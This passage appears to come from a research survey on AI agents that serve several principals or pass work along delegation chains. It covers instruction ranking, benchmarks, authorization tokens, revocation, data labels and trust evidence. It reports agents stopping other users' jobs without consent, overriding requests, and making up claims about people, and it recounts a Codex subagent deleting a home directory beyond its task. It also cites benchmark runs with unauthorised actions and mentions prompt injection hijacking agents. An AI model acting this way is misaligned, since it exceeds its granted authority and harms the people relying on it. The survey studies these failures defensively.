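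OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, which ranks instructions in what OpenAI (2025) calls a chain of command. Its main levels are root, system, developer and user. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) says that every policy and instruction has a level, and that the model should follow the higher one in a conflict. Developers and users cannot override the hard rules at the top. Many other policies are defaults that rank below user instructions, so a user who asks for a roast can normally get one despite the default policy against abuse. According to *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a commentary on the February 2025 version, the model ignores instructions in untrusted data by default. Within a level, explicit instructions take priority over implicit ones, and later ones over earlier ones.

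These rankings settle some conflicts and leave others open:

| Conflict | What the ranking gives |
|---|---|
| The company that deploys the agent forbids what a user asks for | The company usually prevails, within the developer's limits |
| A user's request contradicts text planted in a supplier's listing | The user prevails |
| The other side's agent demands a concession | The demand carries no authority |
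| A user claims to speak for the operator | Only a user's authority without verification, though Claude can accept a request to be more cautious |
| Two users of equal rank want opposite things | No winner from rank alone; under OpenAI's 2025 tie-break, the later message |

The tie-break makes sense when one person changes their mind, but between two people it favors whoever writes last, so Alice and Bob could keep reversing each other's release date until the agent acts. OpenAI tests whether its models follow all applicable instructions except those that conflict with a higher-authority one. If Alice asks for Monday and Bob for Friday, neither instruction outranks the other, so the exception does not apply, but the agent cannot follow both.

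An operator can prevent many such conflicts by saying in advance who decides what, for example that Alice controls the release date and Bob the budget. This works inside a company because both accept the company's authority. Rivals may have no such authority in common. If the buyer and the wholesaler shared an agent run by the marketplace, the marketplace would be the operator and they would be users. The marketplace would then outrank both in the agent's instructions, even though it has no right to decide what chairs should cost.

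In *Claude's Constitution Needs a Bill of Rights and Oversight*, the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, argues that Anthropic's document lacks both safeguards for users and procedures for settling tensions between its aims. The first criticism goes too far, because Anthropic does list limits on what operators may do to users. The second is more relevant here, because when two users have equal claims, an agent needs a procedure for settling conflicts between them more than it needs another level of rank.

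### How well models apply a given ranking

Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, tested 26 models on serving several simulated users. They describe the shared agent's task as choosing the action a that maximises a weighted sum of the users' utilities:

maximise w₁U₁(a) + w₂U₂(a) + … + w_N U_N(a), subject to rules on authority and access

When principals have equal authority, the hard part is choosing the weights w. The benchmark fixes these weights in advance, so it measures whether models obey a given policy.

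In the first task, users with authority levels from 1 to 10 give conflicting instructions. For example, a chief executive may want to halt the development of a model while an engineer wants to continue it and blog about it. The agent must select the valid instructions and carry them out. Its selection score falls if it accepts an instruction it should refuse or refuses one it should accept. In the second task, the agent guards confidential data such as salaries. It must answer authorised users and turn away others, some of whom invent permissions or apply pressure over several rounds. In the third task, the agent schedules a meeting for people who may not reveal all their constraints at once.

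| Model (scores out of 100) | Selecting instructions | Carrying them out | Protecting data | Serving authorised users | Scheduling meetings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 89.0 | 92.2 | 98.1 | 92.9 | 80.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.9 | 93.1 | 91.1 | 84.1 | 69.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 97.3 | 93.4 | 98.6 | 73.9 | 64.8 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 96.9 | 89.3 | 99.9 | 60.4 | 68.5 |

The best models are good at working out who outranks whom, but they carry out the right instructions less reliably when users' requests conflict. GPT-5.6-Sol's accuracy falls from 94.2 when requests are compatible to 86.8 when they clash. It achieves a near-perfect privacy score, but in doing so fails many people who were entitled to an answer. Claude Sonnet 5 is more helpful to authorised users, but its privacy score drops from 99.7 in the first round to 91.1 in the tenth.

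Yang and colleagues also reran some tasks on four older models to find out how much of the difficulty came from having several users. In the scheduling task, success rose by 15 to 32 points when one organiser spoke for everyone under the same constraints, so keeping track of separate people was a large part of the problem. The effect on privacy differed between models. Claude Sonnet 4.5's privacy score fell by 20 points over a conversation when other users were present and by 7 when it was alone with the attacker. GPT-5.2 leaked nothing when other users were present but leaked in 32% of the conversations where it faced the attacker alone.

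Making the ranking more explicit did not reliably help. When the models were given a verified list of each user's authority and a procedure for resolving conflicts, Qwen3-30B improved by 7.3 points, Claude Sonnet 4.5 got worse by 5.8, and the other two showed no clear change. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also scored 6.7 points lower when a junior employee held the highest authority, even though the prompt stated that authority did not depend on job titles. So a company that puts a junior specialist in charge of a task cannot assume the agent will treat that person as in charge.

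The scores come from invented offices with simulated users, and the scheduling results depend heavily on which model simulates those users. Switching to a weaker model lowered success by 3 to 28 points. For scheduling, the comparisons between models are therefore more informative than the absolute scores, since all the models were tested with the same simulated users.

### One agent for everyone or one agent each

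If serving several people is so difficult, giving each person a separate agent might seem better. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, compared the two arrangements in 77 scenarios. One agent served everybody, or each user had an agent and these agents could exchange messages. A third version did not let the agents message each other. In each of the four settings, the users competed for something:

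- Between 4 and 16 researchers shared an overnight budget for AI computing. In one scenario, their jobs needed 288 million tokens and the budget was 100 million.
- Four programmers each wanted a code change merged before a release deadline, but there was not enough testing capacity for all of them.
- Urgent patients needed appointments at a fully booked clinic, which had to move routine patients to make room.
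- Groups arranged a shared food order or trip. One member had a particular request, such as ordering only a side dish.

Separate agents did worse on average in every setting. The table gives results for Claude Opus 5, with Claude Sonnet 5 in brackets:

| Setting | Measure | One shared agent | Separate agents with messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | Value of finished jobs, as a share of the best possible | 64% (32%) | 30% (12%) |
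| Code changes | Value of merged changes, as a share of the best possible | 92% (93%) | 81% (78%) |
| Clinic | Urgent patient seen in time and routine patient rebooked | 84% (74%) | 71% (65%) |

In the group bookings, the shared agent honoured the special request about twice as often. In the computing setting, the separate agents achieved only 7% (2%) of the possible value without messages. But in the clinic, where they could also share information through patient notes, Opus 5 agents did better without direct messages.

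In the computing setting, many separate agents never acted. The share of Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66% in groups of four to 10% in groups of sixteen. GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run, while Opus 5 agents never did. In group bookings, at least one agent overrode the special request in 65% to 77% of runs, depending on the model. More than half of the runs with Claude agents also contained a made-up claim about a person, which bears on how far agents should trust their peers. Claude Opus 5, one of the two Claude models tested, judged these claims.

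Some of these failures had simple causes. In at least 94% of completed runs, the special request was sent to the agent that placed the booking, but that agent had it in view when it committed in only 47% to 67%. Paliskara and colleagues blocked checkout until the agent had read its messages. When they reran the failed Opus 5 cases with this check, 73% succeeded, against 46% in a plain rerun. In the clinic, Opus 5's success rate rose to 95% when every agent was told to book urgent patients the same day, act on what it heard from relatives and finish the booking before ending the call. The shared agent had reached 84% without those instructions.

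The comparison is therefore good evidence that current agents coordinate badly by default, but weaker evidence that principals should share an agent. Clear procedures let separate agents match or beat the shared agent in some settings. When a lead agent ranked jobs by value, separate Claude agents also beat the shared agent in groups of four and eight in the computing setting. Much of the shared agent's advantage may thus have come from having one agent set priorities, which a group can arrange without merging its agents.

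The shared agent also had an easier task than it would have between rivals. It saw everyone's requests in one place, which in the chair purchase would include the buyer's $8,000 ceiling and the wholesaler's lowest price. The simulated users' requests allowed useful compromises, and the users could not misreport them in response to how the agent set priorities. An agent that does well by trusting stated deadlines might do much worse once users learn that urgent jobs go first.

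The scores in the computing setting also count total value, which can be high even if some users get nothing. Opus 5 spread results more evenly than Sonnet 5 and the GPT models, but the researchers, not the users, set the value of each job.

### A rule for equals

Alice and Bob still need a rule for choosing the release day, and the obvious ones all have flaws. Requiring them to agree favours whoever loses least from delay. If the agent waited for them to agree, Monday and Wednesday would pass while they argued, and Bob would get Friday.

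Payments can make honesty worthwhile. Suppose each point is worth $100 and each person pays for the loss their presence causes the other. Without Alice, Bob would get Friday, worth $600 to him. If both are honest, he gets Wednesday, worth $400, so Alice pays $200 and comes out $200 ahead. If she exaggerates to get Monday, Bob gets nothing and she pays $600, which cancels her gain. But the money must go to a third party, because paying it to Bob would give him a reason to inflate his own scores. Businesses might accept this, but two colleagues are unlikely to pay a third party every time they schedule a release.

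The agent could also ask Alice and Bob for one day each and choose the middle day among Alice's, Bob's and a fixed default of Wednesday. They would get Wednesday, and neither could gain by naming a false favourite. The rule avoids Gibbard's theorem by assuming that people like a day less the further it is from their favourite. It would fail if Bob liked both Monday and Friday but had a customer visit on Wednesday, and Fickinger and colleagues expect such preferences to be common in real tasks. Someone also has to choose the default, and that day is the outcome whenever the two favourites lie on either side of it.

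Fairness is also a problem. Giving everyone ten points treats a mild preference the same as a desperate need, but letting people state how much they care lets them exaggerate again. Even if everyone answers honestly, maximising the total benefit and protecting whoever does worst can lead to different choices.

Once it had the scores, an ordinary program could apply any of these rules exactly. The language model would still have to turn a conversation into scores, and a user could influence those scores by writing more forcefully or more often. Yang and colleagues leave the weighing of users' preferences to future work, and the users in *Worse Together* do not learn to game their agent. An adequate test would need users of equal rank who can lie and learn from earlier decisions, and would have to measure how fairly the agent treats them and how much they gain by lying.

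## How do limits on authority and data survive a chain of agents?

When principals have separate agents, those agents have to pass work to one another, along with the limits each principal set. In the chair purchase, the office manager who wants the chairs never speaks to the carrier that delivers them. Every limit reaches the carrier through the purchasing agent, which may shorten it, misstate it or leave it out.

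### What the last tool can know about the user

Suppose the manager tells the purchasing agent to arrange delivery by 3 July. The purchasing agent asks the carrier's agent to book a slot. The carrier's agent then calls the booking service for the loading dock at the company's building, which the landlord runs. In a simple set-up, each agent uses its own account:

| Step | What passes | What the recipient can know about the manager |
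|---|---|---|
| Manager to purchasing agent | The full instruction, after a login | The manager's identity and exact words |
| Purchasing agent to carrier's agent | A summary of the task, under the purchasing agent's account | Which company is asking, plus whatever the summary includes |
| Carrier's agent to booking service | A request for a slot, under the carrier's account | Nothing |

The booking service can verify that the carrier's agent sent the request, but it cannot check the request against what the manager authorised. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) calls this the transitive delegation problem. If the agent asks for a 7 a.m. delivery, the manager may have wanted that time, the purchasing agent may have misread the instruction, or the carrier may just prefer early deliveries.

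The purchasing agent could forward the manager's own login token, the data that proves the manager has logged in. The booking service could then identify the manager but not the agents, and anyone who copied the token could use it. Token exchange, an internet standard from 2020, identifies the user and the agent separately. As *AI Identity* (2026) explains, the agent presents its own credential and the user's token to an authorisation server, which issues a new token with one field for the user and another for the agent. If the carrier's agent then exchanges that token, the resulting token can list the manager and both agents.

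This helps the booking service only if it accepts tokens from that server, and it also reveals the manager's identity to the landlord. *Bounded Agents* (2026) points out that recording a delegation chain does not reduce the authority that passes along it. For example, the carrier's agent could hold a token that documents the whole chain but still lets the agent do far more than book a slot.

### The confused deputy

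An agent in the middle of a chain often has authority from several sources, and it may use the wrong one. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes the classic case, which took place at Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers. Tymshare's compiler had permission to write in its own directory so that it could keep usage statistics there. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which the user had no right to change. The compiler overwrote it because the file was in the directory where the compiler had permission to write.

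Hardy concluded that the compiler had authority from two sources and could not specify which it was using. Tymshare added a command for switching between the two, but some programs soon needed more than two, and things other than files also needed protection. Hardy preferred capabilities, which are unforgeable references that both identify an object and authorise the holder to use it. A user who wanted debugging output would have to give the compiler a capability for the output file, and the user in this incident had none for the billing file.

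The carrier's agent is a similar deputy because it books slots for many customers. If the purchasing agent asks it to free the 7 a.m. slot, it might cancel another customer's delivery on that customer's authority. Reid and colleagues describe the general pattern, in which an agent without a permission asks an agent that has it, and the second agent treats the request as legitimate. Capabilities would help, since the purchasing agent could not supply one for someone else's slot. However, fixed code in Hardy's compiler would decide which capability went with which output. A language-model agent makes that choice after reading text from strangers, so a prompt injection could lead it to pick the wrong one. Giving the agent only the capabilities it needs for the current job is therefore safer.

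### Who speaks for whom

Lampson, Abadi and colleagues (1992), in *Authentication in Distributed Systems*, gave delegation a formal logic. They use "principal" in the broad engineering sense, which includes machines and keys. Their basic relation is "speaks for", written ⇒. If A speaks for B, others may treat any statement s from A as if B had made it:

if A ⇒ B and A says s, then B says s

A principal can hand this power to anyone it likes:

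if A says (B ⇒ A), then B ⇒ A

The "speaks for" relation carries over from one link to the next, so it gives a carrier's agent more authority than a delivery requires. If the carrier's agent speaks for the purchasing agent, and the purchasing agent speaks for the company, then the carrier's agent can order 400 desks in the company's name.

Lampson and colleagues therefore added two weaker forms. In the first, written B | A, B quotes A. B may be mistaken or lying, so the quotation alone doesn't commit A to anything. In the second, "B for A", B acts on A's behalf. A sets this up by declaring that B, when quoting A, speaks for "B for A", and B has to accept with a matching declaration because both contribute to what follows. The landlord could then let "carrier for company" book slots without giving the carrier all of the company's rights. But the declarations would prove only that the company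 chose this carrier to act for it, so the landlord would still have only the carrier's word that the company wants 7 a.m.

Both sides also need a way to decide whose declarations to accept. In *Decentralized Trust Management*, Blaze, Feigenbaum and Lacy (1996) argued that systems should check what a cryptographic key is authorized to do, instead of identifying who holds it, as systems of their time did. A seller who receives a purchase order, for example, needs to know whether the key that signed it may authorize such an order. Their PolicyMaker system ties keys directly to permitted actions, so a key could be allowed to sign orders for up to $500 alone and up to $5,000 with a second signature.

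In PolicyMaker, each party writes its own policy. The policy can let third parties vouch for others, and can limit what they vouch for and how long the chain of vouching may be. A request succeeds if a chain leads from the local policy to the requesting key and the request passes the test at every link. Blaze and colleagues rejected a single global hierarchy of certifying authorities because it often forces competitors into unreasonable trust relationships. With separate policies, the carrier and the landlord could judge the same credential differently, which is appropriate if they face different losses. But credentials can only add permissions, so withdrawing a permission requires a separate mechanism.

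### Each handover may only narrow

The main rule for chains is that a delegate never receives more authority than the delegator had:

authority after handover k ⊆ authority after handover k − 1 ⊆ … ⊆ authority the user granted

Security researchers use the term "attenuation" for the rule that an agent may narrow the authority it passes on but not widen it. If the manager allows spending of up to $8,000 and delivery by 3 July, the purchasing agent may let the carrier's agent spend $200 and book one slot between 1 and 3 July. The carrier's agent may then pass on the right to book a slot on 2 July, but not on 4 July.

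Tokens called macaroons enforce this with a chain of signatures. Each added restriction produces a new signature:

new signature = HMAC(old signature, added restriction)

HMAC is a keyed function that is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. If an agent passes on only the new signature, the next agent can add restrictions but not remove any. The issuer has the original key, so it can recompute and check the whole chain. *AGENTCAP* (2026) has each delegator sign its handover and rejects any request for wider authority as malformed. Before an action, it checks that every link back to the first token is valid at that moment.

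Across organisations, it may be unclear whether one permission is narrower than another. Dollar amounts are easy to compare, but "reschedule delivery" may or may not fall within "manage bookings". *Overlaying Governance* (2026) notes that attenuation requires permissions to be ordered by meaning. According to *AI Identity*, services have no shared vocabulary for comparing permissions this way, so they cannot automatically reject a step that widens authority.

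Narrowing each permission also leaves two gaps. *Bounded Agents* gives the example of a token that allows an agent to read documents and send email. Both permissions may be necessary, but together they let the agent send confidential documents to an outsider. Separate spending limits can also add up. If the purchasing agent gives four helpers a limit of $8,000 each, no helper has more authority than the purchasing agent, but together they can spend $32,000. Preventing this requires a shared record of what the agents have already done. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, describe *Bounded Agents* as one system that keeps such a record, tracking history and budgets and admitting actions one at a time.

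### What deployed protocols leave out

Dantuluri and Sundi (2026), in *Delegation Without Trust*, ask whether these limits would hold if an attacker completely controlled the output of an agent's language model. They set five goals:

1. A hijacked agent cannot use more authority than it received.
2. Each handover can only narrow authority.
3. A thief cannot use a stolen credential outside the running program that received it.
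4. The system can promptly withdraw a compromised agent's authority.
5. Every privileged action leads back to a delegation chain.

LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen, three popular frameworks for building agents, met none of the eight requirements that Dantuluri and Sundi derived from these goals. By default, they leave such controls to the developer. The authorisation rules of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools, did better, because they tie each token to one server and let that server check it. But they don't narrow authority at each handover or record which agent delegated to which. Many live servers fall short of even these rules. Dantuluri and Sundi cite a survey of 7,973 live MCP servers in which more than 40% offered tools without any authentication.

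None of the nine standards they reviewed covers everything either:

| Standard | Records the chain | Narrows authority | Ties a credential to its holder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token exchange | Yes | Partly | No |
| SPIFFE/SPIRE (identities for running programs) | Partly | No | Yes |
| Macaroons | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Biscuit (a newer token of the same kind) | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| MCP authorisation | Partly | No | Partly |

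These ratings reflect the two researchers' interpretation of the specifications. They ran only one of the three frameworks, LangGraph, using a script in place of a model, and inspected the code of the other two. They also work for VotalAI, which sells a product based on the same principles.

One proposed solution is a broker, a program between agents and tools that issues a new, narrower and short-lived token at each handover and checks every call. It resisted 11 attacks on its design and accepted none of 200,000 forged tokens. In simulations with 8,100 possible actions, a compromised helper with an ordinary shared credential could perform all of them, while one behind the broker could perform 1.5 on average. That average is the size of the task the simulation assigned, so it confirms that the broker enforces its limits but doesn't show how narrow the limits of a real task could be. The broker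 also wouldn't stop a hijacked purchasing agent from spending $8,000 on bad chairs if the purchase was within the agent's limits.

The third goal depends on authenticated workload identity, meaning reliable proof of which running program is making a call. Dantuluri and Sundi call this assumption "load-bearing", and in one test an attacker who presented the victim's identity could use the stolen token. Their design also assumes that everyone trusts the broker, whose secret key signs all the tokens. This is reasonable within one company, but the buyer, the carrier and the landlord would have to agree on one operator or run several brokers that recognise each other's tokens.

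### Do limits survive delegation in practice?

A broker can enforce a limit only if somebody states it correctly. In July 2026, a user asked OpenAI's coding agent Codex to clean up one project directory, and a subagent deleted most of the user's home directory. *MasDrift* (Xu, Zhang et al., 2026) cites this incident as motivation for a benchmark that measures how well limits survive when nobody is attacking the system.

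The benchmark has 600 office tasks in eight fields, such as finance and healthcare. Each combines required work with actions that the user has reserved. For example, an agent has to check supplier invoices and prepare a batch of payments, but it must not pay anyone before the user approves. The tools for preparing and paying are both available, so the temptation comes from the ordinary drive to finish the job. Xu and colleagues compared a single agent, networks of two to eight peers, and trees in which supervisors pass work down through one to three levels. With and without defences, they recorded 90,000 runs. These are the averages for five models without defences:

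| Arrangement | Tasks completed | Tasks with an unauthorised action |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 85.1% | 0.4% |
| Peers | 86.1% | 0.7% |
| Supervisors, one level | 93.9% | 2.7% |
| Supervisors, two levels | 98.1% | 11.7% |
| Supervisors, three levels | 98.6% | 19.8% |

Adding the third level raised completion by half a point and unauthorised actions by eight points. At every tree depth, more than 70% of the lost limits disappeared at the first handover. Deeper trees therefore mostly gave agents more chances to violate a limit that had already been lost. Deeper trees also involved more handovers and more access to tools, so the increase can't be attributed to depth alone.

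A cautious model at the end of the chain can hide the loss of a limit by acting within it anyway. GPT-5.6 Sol lost or weakened the limit in 44.7% of its multi-agent runs, more than any other model, yet all-Sol teams rarely broke it. When Sol supervised agents running the cheaper GPT-5.4 Nano, unauthorised actions rose from 1.0% to 24.9% of tasks in the supervisor trees. A company doesn't choose which model the carrier uses, so if it tests its own agent with equally careful partners, it could badly underestimate the risk.

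Xu and colleagues then tested two defences. In both, a separate agent turns the user's request into a rule for each tool, and a monitor uses these rules to allow a call, ask for confirmation or refuse. In the "Source" version, the monitor always uses the original rules. In the "Chain" version, the rules travel with the task, and each agent may narrow but never widen them. Chain stopped every unauthorised action but blocked up to 54.5% of the calls the task required, and task completion fell by up to 36.3 points. The delegating agents could not foresee what later steps would need, so they narrowed the rules too much. Source let a few unauthorised actions through but blocked at most 3.5% of required calls.

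Checking the original request is therefore the better design where one user owns the whole task, as in this benchmark. Between companies, sharing that request would reveal the manager's $8,000 ceiling. The company could keep the request private and answer only "yes" or "no" when the carrier or the landlord asks whether an action is allowed. But the carrier and the landlord would then have to contact the company's monitor before each action, and a seller could still find the ceiling by asking about one price after another.

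### Withdrawing permission during a deal

Permissions also change while agents are working. Reid and colleagues describe a company that authorises its agent to spend up to $20,000 on server hardware. Several days into the negotiation, the company realises it meant $10,000 and corrects the limit in its access system. But the agent checked its authority only at the start, and it closes the deal above the new limit. The seller relied on what looked like a valid authorisation, so the company has to turn to the marketplace's dispute process.

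Reid and colleagues recommend that the agent seek confirmation before it commits, and that the marketplace give principals a cooling-off period. Confirmation makes errors less likely but doesn't rule them out, since the limit could change a second after the check. The two companies would still need to agree which moment counts.

Lampson and colleagues made each delegation expire after about 30 minutes, after which the delegate had to ask for a new one. Under this scheme, the purchasing company's agent would have learned of the new limit within half an hour. An agent that negotiated around the clock would need 48 renewals a day. The researchers did not work out the details for jobs that continue after the user has logged out, as most agents' jobs do.

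An agent that makes one call per second can make 1,800 calls before a 30-minute token expires. *The Bureaucracy of Speed* (2026) compares revocation to cache coherence, the problem of keeping several processors' copies of the same data up to date. Each agent likewise holds a copy of its permission that may be out of date. One remedy the paper considers is to limit the number of actions between checks. If an agent had to check after every 50 calls, it could make at most 50 calls after its permission was revoked, however fast it worked.

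Revocation is harder when agents can narrow tokens themselves, as they can with macaroons. An agent can create a narrower token for a helper even when the issuer is offline, but the issuer then doesn't know who holds it. *The Bureaucracy of Speed* quotes the OpenID Foundation, which develops identity standards, as calling revocation across such chains "largely unsolved". *AGENTCAP* checks for revocation at every link, so each organisation in the chain would have to publish its revocations and keep that service running.

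Revoking too much can also cause harm. If the carrier's agent works for both the company's purchasing team and its facilities team, cancelling the purchasing team's delegation should not stop the facilities team's job. Zhou and Zhang describe VERA, which revokes individual links and lets a shared agent keep its access while another valid path remains. *Agent-ZTA* (2026) separates the authority an agent has received from the part it may currently use, which would let a company suspend a suspicious agent without cancelling its credential. If the companies are rivals, someone would have to decide whose suspicions can trigger a suspension, because a competitor could halt a deal with a false alarm.

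### Who may read combined data

A revocation cannot recall data that another company has already received. Ordinary access control also stops at the first reader. The company can decide whether the carrier may read its delivery contacts, but not whom the carrier tells. Myers and Liskov (1997), in *A Decentralized Model for Information Flow Control*, addressed this by attaching a label to the data itself. The label lists the data's owners and, for each owner, the readers whom that owner permits. Only readers whom every owner permits may read the data:

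effective readers = readers permitted by owner 1 ∩ readers permitted by owner 2 ∩ …

Let A be the company's accounts team, B the carrier's agent, C the company's facilities team and D the wholesaler's warehouse. The company lets {A, B, C} read its delivery contacts, and the wholesaler lets {B, D} read its packing list. A delivery plan that draws on both belongs to both owners:

{A, B, C} ∩ {B, D} = {B}

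Only the carrier's agent may read the plan, although the facilities team has to unload the chairs. The wholesaler could solve this by adding C to its own list, so the effective readers would be {B, C}. Myers and Liskov call this declassification. Each owner can relax only its own part of the label, so no central authority is necessary, and the company cannot release the wholesaler's data to new readers. But the list of effective readers shrinks quickly as sources accumulate. If the plan also used data released only to {A, D}, nobody could read the plan.

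The model assumes that a trusted platform runs the programs and enforces the labels. The carrier controls its own computers, so the company would have to rely on the carrier to respect its label or find a way to verify that it does.

### Why paraphrased text is hard to label

In an ordinary program, a compiler can trace which inputs contribute to a result and work out the result's label before the program runs. This kind of tracing isn't possible with a language model, because any part of the text it has read may affect any word it writes. The safe approach is to give its output the combined label of everything it has read. An agent that has read twenty documents from different owners might then not be allowed to share its output with anyone.

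Searching the output for secrets is less restrictive but misses paraphrases. Suppose the seller asks for $7,600 and the purchasing agent replies, "We can manage that, and a little more if you deliver early." A search for the $8,000 ceiling would find nothing, but the reply reveals that the ceiling is above $7,600. Reid and colleagues suggest giving the model placeholders instead of real values and filling them in afterwards. This protects names and account numbers well, but it can't protect a ceiling that the agent has to reason about to negotiate.

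Xu and colleagues faced the same difficulty when they measured leaks. A simple program could track distinctive names, amounts and identifiers, but they needed a language model to judge whether the meaning of confidential content had reached the wrong reader. In a check against 141 human judgements, the model found every leak, but 22% of the leaks it reported were false alarms. That error rate is tolerable in a benchmark, but a filter with the same rate would hold up many legitimate messages.

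Some systems keep the labels outside the model. Dantuluri and Sundi describe two, CaMeL and FIDES. CaMeL derives a plan from the user's trusted request and confines the agent to it. FIDES tracks labels as an agent works and enforces rules on where the data may go. Such controls still need rules for releasing information. Myers and Liskov give the example of a medical study in which a trusted program removes identifying details from patient records before researchers see them. Someone has to decide whether the edited records still identify anyone, and for free text written by a language model, that decision requires judging what the text means.

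### Permission for a purpose

Scopes and labels also don't record why a principal gave permission. Suppose the company gives the carrier the manager's phone number so that the driver can call on arrival. The scope might be "read this number until 3 July". If the carrier's sales agent reads the number on 2 July and calls to offer a storage contract, it stays within the scope but uses the number for a purpose the company didn't approve.

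*SentinelAgent* (2026) tries to pass the purpose along the chain with tokens that contain the permitted actions and a statement of intent. The statement is stored both as text and as a vector, a list of numbers that represents the text's meaning, so a checker can compare a later request with the original intent. But two texts can be close in meaning and still differ in a way that matters, as "call the manager about the delivery" and "call the manager about delivery insurance" do. A hijacked agent could also word its request to match the token. If a language model makes the comparison, the decision again depends on a component that an attacker may be able to influence.

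The company could translate some purposes into narrower scopes, for example by giving the driver a temporary number that forwards one call on the delivery day. This works when the company can list the legitimate uses in advance, but people often state a purpose because they can't list those uses. A driver stuck in traffic might have a good reason to call twice, or to pass the number to a second driver.

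Once the carrier has the real number, the misuse happens inside the carrier's own systems, where the company's broker cannot check it. The company and the carrier may also disagree about whether it was misuse. Zhou and Zhang argue that a restriction must keep its meaning when it passes from one system to another, but there is not yet a shared vocabulary that the carrier's agent could use to determine whether "for delivery" covers a customer-satisfaction call the next day.

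## What do identities, signatures and proofs establish about another agent?

The company cannot inspect the carrier's or the wholesaler's systems, so it must judge their agents by evidence they can send. *Inter-Agent Trust Models* (Hu and Rong, 2025) sorts such evidence, and the safeguards that can replace it, into six kinds.

### Six kinds of evidence and safeguard

| Kind | Example from the chair purchase | What it shows | What it takes for granted |
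|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | The sales agent's profile promises next-day delivery | What the agent or its owner asserts | Good faith, or someone who later exposes a lie |
| Brief | An auditor's signed certificate for the sales agent | A third party vouched for some property on some date | A careful, honest issuer who withdraws outdated certificates |
| Proof | A signed order, or evidence of which program ran | An action took place, or a computation followed stated rules | Sound cryptography or hardware, and a task precise enough to check |
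| Stake | A deposit that the wholesaler loses if it cheats | Cheating has a price | Someone can establish fault, and the deposit exceeds the gain |
| Reputation | Ratings from earlier buyers | How past deals went, according to the raters | Honest ratings and lasting identities |
| Constraint | A payment card with an $8,000 limit | The most that the agent can spend with that card | Limits without loopholes |

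A brief is stronger evidence than an agent's own claim because a third party has digitally signed it. The signer uses a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the holder of the private key signed exactly this text. A hijacked sales agent can call itself certified, but it can't forge the auditor's signature. Signing its own profile helps much less. The buyer can then check that nobody altered the profile in transit, but not whether the agent will deliver the next day as the profile claims.

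Both sides must accept the issuer of a brief, as they must the token broker. *Trust Without Trusting* (2026) raises the same problem for SAGA, a system in which a central provider enforces the rules. Certificates also go out of date. If an auditor tests the sales agent in May and the wholesaler rewrites the agent's instructions in June, a certificate valid until December is still based on a test of the old version.

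A constraint provides no evidence about the agent. The card limit holds whether the agent is honest or hijacked, so Hu and Rong call constraint a substitute for trust.

Current protocols combine these kinds differently. In Google's Agent-to-Agent protocol (A2A), each agent publishes an AgentCard that lists its identity, skills and contact details. The card is a claim, and A2A doesn't specify how to check that the agent has the skills listed. The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), from Google, PayPal and others, uses a signed mandate that can record a spending cap, a summary of the cart and whether a person was present. A seller can later use the mandate to show that the company authorised the purchase, but not that the purchasing agent chose well. Ethereum's ERC-8004, a proposed blockchain standard, adds public registries for agents' identities, reputations and validation results. Agents can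 skip validation unless a counterparty insists on it.

Hu and Rong conclude that no single kind of evidence is enough and recommend stricter evidence as the possible harm grows. Claims and briefs would do for browsing a catalogue. Small, reversible payments would need signed instructions and perhaps a small deposit, while large ones would need proofs and a deposit that matches the worst loss. Their comparison is based on the protocols' designs, not on experiments. Rivals would also still have to agree on what counts as a large payment. An $8,000 order may be the buyer's biggest purchase of the year but only one of hundreds that the wholesaler handles that day. Combining several kinds of evidence helps only if they fail independently. If the sales agent's certificate, deposit and ratings are all tied to one key, a thief who steals that key gets the benefit of all three.

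### What an agent's identity identifies

Most of this evidence is about a particular identity, usually a cryptographic key. With AI agents, the key could stand for several different things:

| What the key stands for | What this is useful for | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The model | Predicting behaviour, spotting shared flaws | Thousands of unrelated agents may use the same model |
| The program, including its instructions and tools | Matching an audit to the agent it covered | Which copy is acting, and for whom |
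| The running instance | Stopping one compromised copy | It may exist for only minutes and have no history |
| The operator | Contracts and complaints | Which of the operator's clients the agent serves |
| The principal | Authority and liability | How the agent will behave |

Technical standards have not always clearly distinguished a piece of software from a running instance of it. Flanagan (2026) reports in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* that engineers at a recent standards meeting discussed whether existing identifiers refer to the software or the instance. The difference matters when an agent creates a subagent, because both may be instances of the same software but have different permissions.

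In the public discussion of *ERC-8004*, an AI developer objected that an agent's signature does not cover its underlying model in either ERC-8004 or A2A. The wholesaler could therefore switch its sales agent to a cheaper, less reliable model overnight and keep the same identity and ratings.

Verifying an agent's identity, even completely, does little to establish how it will behave. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) points out that the certificates behind secure websites authenticate a domain, not the behaviour of whoever runs it. Reyzelman (2026), in *Intent, Not Identity*, compares an identity system for agents to learning who is knocking without learning whether to open the door. Identity is mainly useful for finding out afterwards who was responsible. It can't serve that purpose when people share their own passwords with agents, because the service's records then show only the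 person, whoever acted. This practice has quickly become common, according to *Back to the Future*, a blog post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST wants each agent to have its own identifier and credentials, with a link to the user or system that operates it.

That link reduces privacy. Someone who sees a traveller visit several airline websites learns that the traveller may want to fly. Flanagan contrasts this with a traveller who asks an agent for an affordable flight that suits a medical condition and gets them to a job interview without their employer finding out. If services could connect the agent's requests with one another and with the traveller, they could learn all of this. Companies have the same problem: if the purchasing agent used one identifier everywhere, wholesalers could compare the requests they received and find out how many of them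 it had approached.

Flanagan notes that a service can often check an agent's authority without knowing which person granted it. The agent could also use a different identifier with each service, but it would then have no track record to show a new seller, and a dishonest agent could start again after every complaint. Proof of personhood is an attempt to solve this problem by giving each human exactly one identity. In *From Social Brains to Agent Societies*, the blogger sphelps describes Worldcoin, which scans a person's iris and issues an ID that proves the person is unique without revealing who they are. This makes a Sybil attack harder. But a person or company may have good reasons to run a hundred agents, so a marketplace can't decide how many agents to admit just by counting people.

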